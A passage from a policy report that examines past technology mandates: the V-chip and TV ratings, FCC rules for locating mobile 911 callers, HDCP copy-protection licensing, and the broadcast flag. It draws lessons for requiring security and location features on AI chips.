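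Many parents also did not understand the ratings. In the 2001 Kaiser survey, 62% of parents understood the label for violence, but only 5% understood the one for suggestive dialogue. More than half of parents with children aged two to six did not understand, or had never heard of, the ratings for that age group.

Parents who understood the ratings could not fully rely on them. *Deciphering the V-Chip* (2002), in the *Journal of Communication*, found the age ratings reasonable, but the content labels were missing from the vast majority of programmes that contained violence, sexual behaviour or adult language, so a parent who blocked only by label would have missed most of them. *Industry Television Ratings for Violence, Sex, and Substance Use* (2016) analysed 323 episodes of 17 shows. According to a passage quoted in Crux's *Study cites content creep in making TV ratings unreliable* (2019),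 the ratings failed to distinguish between shows on three of the four behaviours studied, and violence was common even in shows rated for seven-year-olds.

Older televisions also limited the V-chip's effect. The families in the Annenberg follow-up had four sets on average, and several mothers pointed out that a determined child could watch a blocked programme on a set without a V-chip.

Finally, many parents didn't want the V-chip. Of the Annenberg families that never tried it, 32% said they did not need it and another 23% said they trusted their children to choose well. In a 1998 Kaiser survey, 65% of parents had said they would use a V-chip if they had one, according to the National Catholic Register's *Poll Says Most Parents Look To TV Ratings for Guidance*. But parents in that survey were also reluctant to pay for the technology, and this reluctance was probably a better predictor of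 whether they would use it.

### Whether low use means failure

Congress meant use of the V-chip to be optional. Section 551 describes ratings and blocking tools as a "nonintrusive and narrowly tailored" way to help parents, wording that seems intended to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. On this view, the mandate succeeded if parents who wanted to block programmes could do so, even if families who preferred house rules or watching together never used the chip. Parents also buy televisions years before they know what they will need. Several parents in the Annenberg study said the V-chip would be useful once their children were old enough to stay at home alone.

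The ratings also helped parents who never used the V-chip. In 2001, 56% of parents had used the ratings to decide what their children could watch, eight times the share who were blocking programmes. But this required no new hardware, because the ratings appeared on screen and in listings.

The defence works for parents who knew about the V-chip and decided against it, but not for those who didn't know it was there or couldn't get it to work, and the Annenberg study found many of both. The mandate also cost more per user than the price per set suggests. The study supplied about 12 televisions for each family that was using the V-chip a year later. At $5 to $20 a set, that is $60 to $240 per family using it, and the national figure would be higher because households without children had to buy the feature too. Parents who wanted blocking could instead have bought a separate box, which one company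 planned to sell within months of the FCC's 1998 order.

### Reviews of the ratings and the move to streaming

In 2008 Congress told the FCC to study newer blocking technologies for television, phones and the internet. The FCC reported in August 2009 that no single parental control worked across all media. Its report, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center says frequently cited the Annenberg study, led to further inquiry rather than a new mandate.

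In 2019 Congress asked how well the ratings matched what programmes contained. The FCC's staff could not reach a definite conclusion in the 90 days allowed, according to TV Tech's *FCC Unsure of TV Content Ratings Accuracy*. They suggested that the industry board overseeing the ratings carry out random checks and report on complaints. The board now does both, and its checks lead to about two changes a year. It received about a dozen relevant letters and messages from the public in 2025. The industry attributes the low number of complaints to the system's accuracy, but the number may also be low because few parents know the board exists.

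The FCC (2026) opened another review in April, asking whether parents know about the V-chip and whether streaming services apply the ratings consistently. It focused mainly on whether ratings should disclose transgender or non-binary characters or themes in children's programmes. In June, 68 Democratic members of Congress told the FCC that it lacked the authority to prescribe guidelines for ratings (Winslow, *House Dems ‘Strongly Oppose’ FCC Attempts to ‘Censor’ Transgender Content*, 2026). The industry associations argue that any such authority lapsed in 1998, when the FCC accepted their system. In late September, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, was still defending parents' "right" to information about such content (Jacobson, *Carr Slams D.C. Democrats Over TV Gender Identity Concerns*, 2026).

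The V-chip covers a shrinking part of what children watch. Congress wrote the mandate for equipment that receives television signals, and in 1998 the FCC confirmed that it did not extend to internet video, which used incompatible formats and carried no ratings codes. New televisions must still have a V-chip, but it has no effect on programmes watched through a streaming app. A mandate for AI chips could likewise cover less and less if lawmakers defined the chips too narrowly and developers moved to a different kind of processor.

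In September 2024 the polling firm Hart Research surveyed 1,062 parents for the ratings board. 87% said their children had watched programmes on streaming services in the previous two weeks, compared with 51% for live broadcast, cable or satellite television. Many streaming services have their own parental controls, though the V-chip law does not require them. 59% of parents said they used controls on streaming services, apps or mobile devices, while 40% used a V-chip or their cable or satellite company's controls. The survey did not separate the last two, so the share using the V-chip could be much lower.

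## Locating mobile phones that call 911, from 1996

In June 1996 the FCC ordered mobile phone carriers to give emergency call centres the location of people dialling 911, the American emergency number. The FCC set the required accuracy in metres and let carriers decide how to achieve it, whereas the V-chip rules prescribed the signal that a television had to read. This makes the 911 rule the clearest performance mandate among the cases.

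A landline call comes from a fixed address that the telephone company has on record. A mobile call can come from anywhere within range of an antenna, and the caller may be lost or unable to speak. Firehouse's *Wireless Service* called mobile phones a "mixed blessing" for dispatchers, who received reports from remote roads, but often without a good address.

### The two phases of the 1996 order

The FCC's *Revision of the Commission's Rules* (1996) set out two phases. In Phase I, carriers had until 1 April 1998 to start giving the call centre the caller's number and the location of the cell site handling the call. One site can serve a large area, so Phase II required the position of the phone itself. By 1 October 2001, carriers had to locate callers within 125 metres 67% of the time, according to RCR Wireless.

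Carriers had to provide Phase II location data only to call centres that had asked for it, could use it and had a way to recover the cost. Like the V-chip, the feature depended on people outside the industry required to supply it.

There were two main ways to locate a phone. In a *network-based* method, the carrier compares the phone's signal at several antennas to calculate where the phone is. This works with any phone, including old ones, but the carrier has to install equipment throughout its network. In a *handset-based* method, the phone helps to find its own position, typically with a GPS receiver, so only customers with a suitable phone benefit.

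The 1996 order did not specify how carriers should locate callers, but in practice only network-based methods could comply, because the order required locations for all 911 calls in an area from a fixed date and no carrier could replace every customer's phone by then. The FCC's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999) let carriers phase in new handsets instead, but it required handset-based methods to be more accurate. Carriers that chose them also had to start selling the phones early, whether or not any call centre had asked for the data. The phones had to follow common standards so that other carriers using handset-based methods could locate them when they roamed.

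A deadline that covered every AI chip in use could likewise rule out techniques that need new circuitry, without anyone intending it.

### What the accuracy limits mean

The FCC has changed its limits several times:

| Year adopted | What the limit covers | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | All methods | 125 m for 67% of calls |
| 1999 | Network-based methods | 100 m for 67% of calls and 300 m for 95% |
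| 1999 | Handset-based methods | 50 m for 67% of calls and 150 m for 95% |
| 2015 | All methods, indoors and outdoors | 50 m for 80% of calls by 2021, unless the carrier supplies an address |
| 2019 | Height | 3 m above or below for 80% of calls from capable phones |

Suppose a carrier using GPS handsets makes 20 test calls from known places. The estimated position is wrong by 20 metres in 14 calls, 100 metres in five and 3 kilometres in one. The carrier passes because 14 estimates (70%) are within 50 metres and 19 (95%) are within 150 metres. It would still pass if the worst estimate were wrong by 30 kilometres.

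The original limit used the *root mean square*, which is far more sensitive to large errors. To calculate it, testers square each error, average the squares and take the square root. For the 20 calls above, the result is about 670 metres, almost all of it due to the single bad estimate. In 1999 the FCC switched to percentages because they were easier to use and understand.

Requiring accurate locations for a set percentage of calls suits 911 because callers want to be found. A similar percentage would be a poor guide to whether an AI chip's location check could catch smugglers, who might account for most of the failures. An accuracy limit for chips would have to apply to tests in which someone was trying to deceive the system.

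The FCC also had to decide over what area to measure the percentages. A carrier that averaged its results across the country could pass while failing badly in one rural county. The Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO) asked the FCC to apply the limits within each call centre's area. In 2010 the FCC required carriers to comply by county or by call centre area, but gave them until January 2019 to meet the last benchmark, about 17 years after Phase II was originally due in 2001.

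### How a duty on carriers reached phone makers

The FCC placed the duty to locate callers on carriers, as Congress had done with wiretaps in CALEA. The European Union later placed the duty for eCall, its emergency calling system for cars, directly on carmakers.

American carriers chose and sold most of their customers' phones. A carrier that opted for a handset-based method had to order phones that could be located, and a manufacturer that wanted the carrier's business had to supply them. To do so, the manufacturer needed suitable chips. In 1999 the FCC estimated that as many as 20 small companies were developing location technology, and said its rules had created a business opportunity for them.

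Under the 1999 schedule, carriers were to begin selling the new phones by March 2001. The FCC adjusted the schedule in 2000, and the final target was for 95% of a carrier's subscribers to have the new phones by 31 December 2005. This target applied to phones in use, whereas the tuner rules covered only new sets. Carriers had a continuing relationship with their subscribers and could offer them new phones.

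Most carriers had already missed the Phase I deadline, and many asked for waivers from Phase II. The FCC acknowledged in 2001 that it had known its schedule was "aggressive in light of the need for further technological advancement".

As the 2005 deadline approached, Nextel was expected to need two more years. Rural carriers said many of their customers preferred their powerful 3-watt analogue phones to digital ones, according to RCR Wireless. Two trade associations asked the FCC to suspend the deadline. The FCC refused, saying that suspension "would render meaningless the handset penetration requirement", according to RCR Wireless' *FCC could fine Sprint Nextel, others for failing to meet E-911 mandate*. Sprint, which had merged with Nextel, separately asked for two more years, and the FCC addressed that request in *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Sprint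 Nextel Corporation* (2007).

In August 2007 the FCC proposed fines totalling $2.825 million against three carriers, according to International Business Times' *U.S. moves to fine wireless carriers over 911 service*. Engadget's *FCC gets around to proposing fines for E911 misses* gave their shares at the deadline and the approximate fines:

| Carrier | Subscribers with locatable phones at the deadline | Proposed fine |
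|---|---|---|
| US Cellular | 89% | $500,000 |
| Alltel | 84% | $1 million |
| Sprint Nextel | 81% (Sprint), 74% (Nextel) | $1.3 million |

By the time the FCC proposed the fines, Alltel and US Cellular had reached 95% and Sprint Nextel said it was at 94.7%, according to Phone Scoop's *FCC Proposes Fines For E911 Failure* (2007). The carriers were up to about 20 months late, but they replaced most of the phones in use much faster than television owners had acquired UHF tuners. People replace phones more often than televisions, which probably helped more than the threat of fines.

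The 95% target did not apply to carriers that used network-based methods, so the FCC's rules alone did not put GPS in every American phone. Under a performance mandate, companies can achieve the same result with different hardware. That would be a drawback for AI chips if inspectors needed to check the same component in every vendor's product.

### Indoor calls and the 3-metre limit

By 2014 most mobile calls came from indoors, where satellite signals are weak. A position on a map also did not show firefighters which floor to go to. In 2015 the FCC adopted rules for indoor as well as outdoor calls. Carriers could supply coordinates or a *dispatchable location*, which is a street address plus the flat, office or similar information needed to find the caller.

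Carriers planned to get addresses from a national database of Wi-Fi hotspots and radio beacons inside buildings. They abandoned the plan in February 2020, citing difficulties with testing and a lack of participation by other companies. Cable companies had objected that the locations of their customers' hotspots were commercially sensitive. The carriers could influence phone makers by choosing which phones to buy, but they had no similar influence over cable companies.

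Before setting a limit on height error, the FCC asked carriers to test the available technology. The 2018 tests used air-pressure sensors in phones, since pressure falls with altitude. The FCC noted that in 80% of test calls, the vendor NextNav was accurate to within 1.8 metres and its rival Polaris Wireless to within 4.8 metres. The carriers' trade association, CTIA, proposed a limit of 5 metres for 80% of calls, which both vendors had met, but in 2019 the FCC chose 3 metres.

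RCR Wireless' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?* reports that CTIA wanted more evaluation first, but that both vendors said they could meet the FCC's requirements in time. The FCC therefore had better evidence than it had for its 1978 limits on tuner noise. A storey is about 3 metres high, so a looser limit would often have left rescuers searching several floors. Even an estimate within 3 metres can be one floor too high or too low.

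The first deadline was April 2021, for the 25 largest mobile markets. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon tried to weaken or delay the limit, and the FCC refused in 2020. The pandemic then stopped testing inside buildings, and in February 2021 the three carriers requested waivers. The FCC settled with them that June, and each carrier paid $100,000, agreed to start sending its available height data within a week, and got another year to meet the accuracy limit. Two commissioners, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, objected that the deal relieved the carriers of their obligations, according to Location Business News' *Rather Than Requiring Carriers to Certify This Year, FCC Kicks the Can*. All three carriers certified in June 2022 that they had complied.

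### The test bed and live calls

Measuring a location error requires knowing where the caller really is. Carriers can't establish that for millions of emergency calls, so the FCC's 2015 rules required an independently administered *test bed*, a set of trials in representative buildings. The trials must cover dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas, and use each technology as the carrier will deploy it. A carrier that uses a successful technology on its network is presumed to comply. This is a form of self-certification backed by independent evidence, and carriers don't have to test every building they serve.

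The trials that supported the carriers' 2022 certifications ran from December 2021 to May 2022 and covered two products, Google's Emergency Location Service and Apple's Hybridized Emergency Location. CTIA reported that together they were accurate to within 3 metres for at least 80% of calls. The full results are confidential, and readers cannot tell from the combined figure whether each product would have passed alone.

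The carriers also weighted the results by the share of live 911 calls from each kind of area. Suppose a technology is within 3 metres in 90% of suburban and rural tests but only 60% of urban ones. If 70% of live calls come from suburban and rural areas, the weighted result is 81% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60%), and the technology passes. Yet it fails in cities, where tall buildings make knowing a caller's height most useful. The FCC acknowledged in *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025) that weighting had discounted the urban results, although the agency's rules may have allowed the practice.

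Carriers also report data on live calls in six cities, but the data show only which technology the carriers used, not how far the estimate was from the caller, so the size of the gap between accuracy in tests and in practice is unknown. Before the 3-metre rule took effect, RCR Wireless' *When Z-location doesn’t matter* warned that nobody had tried the technology on actual 911 calls. By 2025 the FCC acknowledged that the height data reaching call centres was often too imprecise or in a format they couldn't easily use.

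The FCC was partly responsible for the format, because it had told carriers to report height above an *ellipsoid*, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface. If a phone is 130 metres above the ellipsoid and the ground beneath it is 100 metres above, the caller is 30 metres up, or about ten storeys. APCO said few call centres had the resources to use such figures. A horizontal error of 50 metres may also place the caller on the correct floor of the wrong building. A carrier can therefore meet an accuracy limit without providing a location that the people who need it can act on.

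### The part played by commercial demand

The Google and Apple products combine GPS with Wi-Fi signals, mobile signals and the phone's own sensors. Such methods supplied the location for 17% of 911 calls on the three nationwide carriers' networks in 2017 and 80% in 2022, according to the FCC. They made locating callers faster and more accurate, especially indoors.

FCC rules did not bind Google or Apple. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to locate phones well, since maps, ride-hailing and local search depend on it, and phones sold in countries without such a mandate got GPS too. The FCC probably brought location technology into many American phones sooner than the market would have, but it was only partly responsible for later improvements.

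Because the FCC mandated performance rather than a specific technique, carriers could easily move from triangulation to GPS and then to hybrid methods without waiting for it to approve a new component. If the FCC had prescribed the best-regarded technique of 1996, it would have chosen network triangulation. But the mandate also led to a succession of missed deadlines and disputes over measurement, and the FCC had to keep tightening the limits because carriers had little reason to exceed them.

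AI chip vendors would have less help from customer demand. Data-centre operators may want attestation for their own security, but few need a chip to prove which country it is in.

### Proposals and decisions in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the FCC proposed requiring a technology to meet the 3-metre limit separately in each of the four kinds of area. Nationwide carriers would have two years to deploy technology that passed, and one year to start reporting height above the ground. Public-safety organisations would be able to obtain detailed test results and challenge them. Carr, by then the FCC's chairman, cited "real-life experience" with the existing rules, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Votes on Rules to Improve Wireless 911 Caller Location Accuracy*.

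The FCC also asked how to increase the number of calls that arrive with an address. Only about 0.9% of calls did in data from 2023 and part of 2024. Shortly before the vote, the FCC added questions about the role of device makers and cable companies, according to Communications Daily's *Public Safety FNPRMs Saw Changes of Note Before Commissioner Approval* (2025). The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposals by early December 2026.

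The FCC did decide a narrower matter in May 2026, when its *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2026) allowed T-Mobile to use Europe's Galileo satellites alongside GPS for 911 calls. American phones had been allowed to receive Galileo signals for other purposes since 2018, but carriers needed separate permission to use them for emergencies, and T-Mobile had waited 20 months for it. A regulator may therefore delay a better technique even under a performance mandate. T-Mobile's obligations also extended to chips, because it promised to require phone makers to build devices that could switch Galileo off in their chipsets if it caused interference.

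Carriers have less influence over phone makers in other respects. In 2020, Verizon and AT&T asked the FCC to make device manufacturers cooperate with them on the height deadlines. *Modernizing the 911 Framework* (September 2026), the FCC's draft inquiry into all its 911 rules, noted that carriers may increasingly depend on device and software makers to meet their own obligations. A carrier can refuse to stock an obscure phone, but it would lose customers if it refused the iPhone. Cloud companies that needed a security feature from Nvidia might face the same difficulty, which is a reason to bind a dominant chip vendor directly as well as through its customers.

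## HDCP copy protection by private licence, from 2000

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a display so that nobody can record a perfect copy. Intel published the first version in February 2000. No law required televisions in general to have HDCP, and no public authority tests it before a set goes on sale. Makers adopted it because film studios would not supply their best material to equipment without it. A maker had to sign a licence with Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP), an Intel subsidiary, to get working keys.

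### How the key exchange keeps out unlicensed makers

A disc player has to decrypt a film before a screen can show it. Without further protection, anyone could then copy the full digital picture from the cable. Under Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000), the player checks that the display is licensed, then encrypts everything it sends.

Each device contains 40 secret keys and a public identifier, which is a string of 20 ones and 20 zeros. When someone connects a player to a display, the two exchange identifiers. Each device then adds up some of its own secret keys, using the positions of the ones in the other device's identifier to choose which. DCP calculates every device's keys from a secret master key so that the two totals always match.

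The table shows a toy version with three keys per device instead of 40. The player is talking to each display in turn.

| Device | Public identifier | Secret keys | Keys it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed player | 110 | 7, 8, 5 | Second and third | 13 |
| Licensed display | 011 | 6, 7, 10 | First and second | 13 |
| Unlicensed display | 011 | 4, 5, 2 (invented) | First and second | 9 |

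Both devices use the total, which never crosses the cable, and a random number from the player to calculate an encryption key and a 16-bit response. The player sends protected video only if the display's response matches its own. The response is as short as the checksum that let users defeat Clipper's access field, but a display that passed by luck would still lack the key to decrypt the picture. The player also repeats the check about every two seconds. So an unlicensed maker can copy the circuits from the published specification but can't invent working keys.

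If someone extracts the keys from a genuine display and puts them in other products, DCP can add that display's identifier to a signed revocation list. Studios distribute the list with new films, and a player that has received it will not send protected video to any listed device. The display still works for unprotected video.

### What makers agree to

Anyone who makes HDCP products or components must sign the *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) with Digital Content Protection (DCP). With some exceptions for parts used only in players, a chip maker may sell HDCP components only to other licensees or DCP-approved distributors, and must check the buyer's status before delivery. These rules extend the licence's obligations to companies further down the supply chain.

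A maker pays an annual fee of $15,000, plus $15,000 for a million sets of keys or $3,000 for 10,000. This comes to 3 cents per display for a maker that sells a million a year and $1.80 for one that sells 10,000. According to Digital Content Protection's website, the maker has to sign and pay the annual fee before it receives the licence and instructions for ordering keys. The licence works as a condition of market access without customs officers or a regulator, because a display without keys cannot show protected films.

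The *compliance rules* in the licence limit what a product may do with a film. A display may hold decrypted video only as long as it takes to process and show the picture. It may not send the video through an analogue socket, and may send it digitally only if it protects it again. Makers also may not use the identifiers to collect information about a person or device. Location checks on AI chips would use a chip's identity for roughly the purpose this clause forbids.

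DCP can change its rules, but makers get 12 months to comply with new compliance or robustness rules and 18 months for a new specification. Units already shipped are exempt.

The penalties are large compared with the fees. A maker that seriously breaches the compliance or robustness rules owes DCP its profits on the products concerned, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million. DCP can also end the licence if the maker doesn't correct the problem within 30 days. Studios that have signed their own agreement with DCP can ask a court to stop the sale of a non-compliant product, so enforcement does not depend on DCP's willingness to act. Foreign makers must accept New York law and the authority of American courts, so the licence reaches companies that a US agency would normally need an import rule to reach.

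Makers have some protection against revocation. DCP may revoke a key if someone has cloned, stolen or disclosed it, or if a court, the National Security Agency or another competent authority requires it. It may not revoke the keys of a whole product line merely because the maker broke the rules. The maker normally gets 15 business days' notice and can take the dispute to arbitration. If a court allows an urgent revocation that the arbitrator later finds unjustified, DCP must restore the keys or pay up to $25 per device. But its total liability is capped at one year's fee, enough to cover 600 devices at $25 each.

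### Robustness rules in practice

A display owner who wants to copy films has both the device and plenty of time to work on it. The licence therefore has robustness rules, which set a required level of resistance according to the tools an attacker might use:

| Attacker's tools | Examples in the licence | Required resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Widely available | Screwdrivers, jumpers, soldering irons | Must not be enough to defeat the protection |
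| Specialised but affordable | Memory-chip readers, debuggers, decompilers | Must not be enough to defeat the protection |
| Professional | Logic analysers, chip disassembly systems | May defeat it, but only with difficulty |

The licence bans any switch, service menu or cuttable wire that turns the protection off. Makers must put the keys where nobody can reasonably read them, and software must detect changes to its own code. Replacing a protected part of a display should carry a serious risk that the display will no longer show protected films, so the licence suggests soldering such parts instead of using sockets.

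Makers check their own products. The licence includes a 19-question checklist on which a named test engineer describes how the product protects its keys. *A Note about Licensing and Compliance*, from Digital Content Protection (DCP), "strongly recommends" a separate compliance test. DCP may buy products in shops and examine them. A studio that suspects a weak design can ask for a review by an independent expert, but the maker may refuse, and nobody may treat the refusal as evidence against the maker.

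If new attacks mean that a product would no longer meet the robustness rules, the maker must stop selling it within 18 months of learning of them. A maker is not in breach merely because a purpose-built device for removing HDCP exists, but under the addendum for version 2, widespread use of such a device can prompt a review of whether makers must change their designs.

These rules show that a private body can write one security standard for hundreds of competing products without prescribing their circuits. The standard would be much too low for AI chips, because HDCP products only have to be difficult to defeat with professional equipment, which a smuggler with millions of dollars' worth of hardware could afford. The tachograph rules are a better model because they are stricter and require independent laboratory tests.

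### Why makers had to sign

Studios require HDCP through the contracts under which they supply films. The HDCP licence itself does not specify which films need protection. Warner Bros. requires HDCP in many of its licences for pay-per-view, video on demand and other premium services, according to Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015). For Blu-ray discs, the terms come from AACS LA, the body that licenses the discs' encryption. AACS LA's *AACS Content Provider Agreement* (2012) refers to a list of authorised digital outputs.

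A company that makes disc players is therefore bound by two licences. It must obey the disc licence to decrypt discs. The HDCP licence requires the part of the player that handles HDCP to report whether encryption is working and whether any connected device is on the revocation list, so that the player can withhold the film if necessary.

Owners of displays without HDCP got a worse picture or none. TechPowerUp's *Leaked HDCP Master Key Legit* (2010) noted that people without HDCP displays could still watch high-definition material, but in degraded quality. AACS LA's *AACS1 Adopter Agreement* (2022), the licence for player makers, defines one reduced resolution as at most 415,000 pixels per frame, about a fifth of the pixels in a full high-definition picture.

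This gave television makers the opposite incentive to the one they had faced with UHF. A maker that left out HDCP saved a few cents, but its high-definition televisions could not properly show high-definition films. Each company had a reason to adopt HDCP whatever its rivals did, so no common deadline was needed. By the end of 2015 DCP had more than 550 licensees, including device makers, resellers and studios.

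The royalty for HDMI, the usual cable connection for televisions, also falls from 5 cents to 4 cents per product if the maker includes HDCP and uses the HDMI logo, according to Symmetry Electronics' *What are the licensing costs associated with HDMI*. For a maker of a million sets, that saving would cover a third of the cost of HDCP. A document published by EFF, a digital-rights group, includes HDCP in a proposed list of approved outputs for the broadcast flag, a scheme to mark digital television programmes against copying.

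### The law behind the licence

DCP's licence bound only those who signed it, so it couldn't stop anyone else from selling a box that removed the encryption. To stop such sales, the studios relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted works and selling tools designed mainly for that purpose. HDCP is one of these access controls, as Hudson Institute's *EFF Dealt Another Blow in Attempt to Strike Down Section 1201* explains.

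The DMCA does not require electronics makers to build in any particular protection, but it makes going without a licence much less attractive, because a company that bypasses HDCP risks a lawsuit even if it has no contract with anyone. HDCP is therefore a mandate that no statute requires but that still relies partly on public law.

The inventor Andrew "bunnie" Huang, who wanted to sell a video device that could circumvent HDCP, and the cryptographer Matthew Green challenged section 1201 under the First Amendment. In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected their challenge, holding that the section regulates conduct and not speech, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*.

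The DMCA may also have made HDCP's flaws harder to discuss. Niels Ferguson, another cryptographer, found weaknesses in the early 2000s but did not publish them because of the law. A statute that protected the security features of AI chips would need a clear exception for researchers, or regulators might learn about flaws after attackers do.

### Displays left behind by new versions

Owners of high-definition sets and monitors made without HDCP were the first to lose out. The keys had to be inside the device, so owners usually could not add them later, and nobody had to offer a replacement. Like the tuner rules, the licence did not apply to old equipment, but this exemption helped owners little because new films still required HDCP.

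The problem recurred with ultra-high-definition (4K) video. Version 2 of HDCP was a redesign, and studios wanted version 2.2 for their 4K films. The licence promises that changes to the specification will not stop older licensed products from working with newer ones, but displays with earlier licensed versions still could not receive films that required 2.2. Techdirt's *Warner Brothers, Intel Begin Futile Legal Assault To Defend Ultra HD* (2016) complained that the new version mostly forced consumers to buy compliant equipment they might not need.

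### The master key and the stripping devices

In September 2010 someone anonymously posted what appeared to be HDCP's master key online. Intel confirmed within days that the key was genuine and could generate working device keys, CBS News reported. Researchers had warned since 2001 that the keys from a modest number of devices would be enough to reconstruct the master key.

Revocation could not repair the damage because it is designed for a few compromised devices, and anyone with the master key could produce keys for new identifiers faster than DCP could list them. The computer scientist Ed Felten concluded in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that HDCP was "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned".

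Version 2 replaced the old arithmetic with standard encryption methods and certificates, according to Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012). DCP signs a certificate for each display, and extracting one display's keys does not reveal DCP's signing key. Version 2 also lets a player estimate how far away the display is by timing its reply. Ping-based location verification for AI chips uses the same principle. Mass-market products can therefore do this kind of check, although HDCP's distances are far shorter and the player itself does the measuring.

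DCP and the studios pursued companies that sold devices for removing HDCP. About two years after the leak, they sued Freedom USA and asked for its products to be seized, according to Tom's Hardware's *Warner Bros, Intel File DMCA Suit Over HDCP Crack Devices*. In 2016 another seller, Ace Deal, agreed to pay $5.2 million and stop selling such devices, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016).

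The most contested case concerned LegendSky, the Chinese maker of HDFury devices. DCP and Warner Bros. sued it on 31 December 2015, alleging that these "strippers" exposed 4K films to copying. LegendSky replied that its products only converted new versions of HDCP to older ones, so that equipment of different ages could work together. According to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims*, it said Netflix, Disney, NBC and CBS had bought them for this purpose, and accused DCP of trying to preserve a monopoly. TechRaptor reported that the case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the claims.

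Both descriptions of the devices may be accurate. Conversion solves a real compatibility problem, but it also leaves new films protected only by an older version of HDCP whose master key is public. AI chip rules would have the same difficulty if newer chips had to trust older ones with weaker security.

Copying continued despite HDCP. According to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection "Stripper"*, pirated 4K films and series from Netflix and Amazon appeared in November 2015, a few days after the first HDFury 4K devices shipped from China. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the copiers used these devices.

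### Why makers kept paying

After the leak, a maker could in principle have generated its own keys and stopped paying DCP. TechSpot reported that Intel expected its several hundred licensees to keep their licences, and that it pointed to DMCA remedies against anyone who exploited the key. Felten also expected mainstream makers to keep theirs. He described HDCP as less a security system than "a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

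Costs explain much of why manufacturers kept their HDCP licences. Giving up the licence would have saved a large maker about 3 cents per television, but the maker would have risked lawsuits from Intel and the studios and the loss of its supply of licensed chips. The studios also had reason to keep demanding HDCP after it could no longer stop skilled copiers. It still made casual copying inconvenient, and it gave them a legal claim against anyone who sold a device for removing it. Contracts and the law therefore sustained adoption after the cryptography had failed.

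For AI chips, the encouraging lesson is that a well-designed chain of contracts can keep every vendor in a scheme for decades. The worrying one is that near-universal adoption is little evidence that the feature still works. HDCP's failure to stop piracy is weaker evidence against chip security than it appears, because one person who defeats HDCP can put a film online for millions, whereas someone who disables the location check on one AI chip gains the use of only that chip. The leak of HDCP's master key is a more relevant warning, because if every vendor's chips relied on a single secret, an attacker who obtained it could defeat them all.

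### What could someone withhold from an AI chip?

HDCP worked as a mandate because a few studios controlled content that nearly every buyer of a high-definition television wanted, and had their own reasons to withhold it from unprotected equipment. Microsoft later had similar influence over PC makers through its certification of Windows computers. Equally effective leverage over AI chip vendors is hard to find.

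The nearest equivalent to a film is a trained model. A developer that lets cloud companies run its models could encrypt the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and release the decryption key only to chips that pass attestation. The developer would have a strong reason to do this because it would make the weights harder to steal. If several leading developers insisted on the same standard, a vendor whose chips could not meet it would lose business from the cloud companies that serve those models. But this would mainly encourage attestation and secure processing, since developers have less reason to care whether a chip reports its location to an export-control office.

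The lever would also do little about training. A company that trains a new model owns it and needs nobody's permission to load it onto a chip. Buyers who only want to run a model can choose one whose weights are free to download.

Vendors could withhold their own software. Nvidia might refuse driver updates or technical support for a chip that failed a security check, which would matter to customers who depend on its programming tools. This would put no pressure on buyers of AMD's or Huawei's chips, and it would give Nvidia's own customers a reason to switch.

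Suppliers further up the chain have broader influence. TSMC could decline to fabricate AI chips that lack the required features, and the few companies that make the fast memory used in these chips could refuse to supply it. Most vendors could not easily replace either. Unlike the studios, these suppliers would lose sales and protect little of their own. They would probably act only if governments told them to, and the private condition would then become a public mandate. An agreement among them to refuse customers might also raise competition concerns, as LegendSky's complaint about DCP illustrates.

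Revocation would be weaker for AI chips for the same reason. A display with revoked keys soon frustrates its owner, who wants to watch new films, but a smuggled AI chip with revoked keys could go on computing for years unless it regularly needed something the smuggler could not get elsewhere. The operating licences that CNAS proposed would create that need, but every vendor would have to build them in, and most would have no commercial reason to do so without a law.

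## The broadcast flag and the limits of agency power, 2003–2005

HDCP let film studios withhold their films from unlicensed displays, but the studios had no similar control over free television, because stations broadcast their programmes unencrypted and any set with the right tuner could show them. The studios therefore asked the FCC for a rule, and in November 2003 it ordered makers of digital receivers to obey the *broadcast flag*, a marker in the signal that instructs a receiver to restrict onward copying. In May 2005, eight weeks before the rule was due to apply, a federal appeals court struck it down because Congress had never given the FCC power over what a television does with a programme after receiving it.

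### How the flag would have worked

The flag was a short string of bits that broadcasters could choose to include in the data accompanying a digital programme. The receiver would check for the flag after its *demodulator* had recovered the digital data from the radio signal. If the flag was present, or the check had not yet been done, the receiver could generally send the programme out in digital form only through a connection or to a recorder that used an approved protection technology.

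The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) aimed to prevent "indiscriminate redistribution" of programmes over the internet, while still letting viewers record them and watch them around the home. The rule covered every device made on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts, including PCs. A company selling standalone demodulators had to get most buyers to promise in writing to put them only in compliant products, or resell them only to companies that had made the same promise.

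The studios wanted receivers that could resist experts. The FCC required them to resist only an "ordinary user", a much lower standard than HDCP's, because it saw the flag as a "speed bump". It pointed out that studios had kept releasing films on DVD after hackers broke the encryption. But an ordinary user who couldn't defeat the flag might still download a programme from someone who had defeated it.

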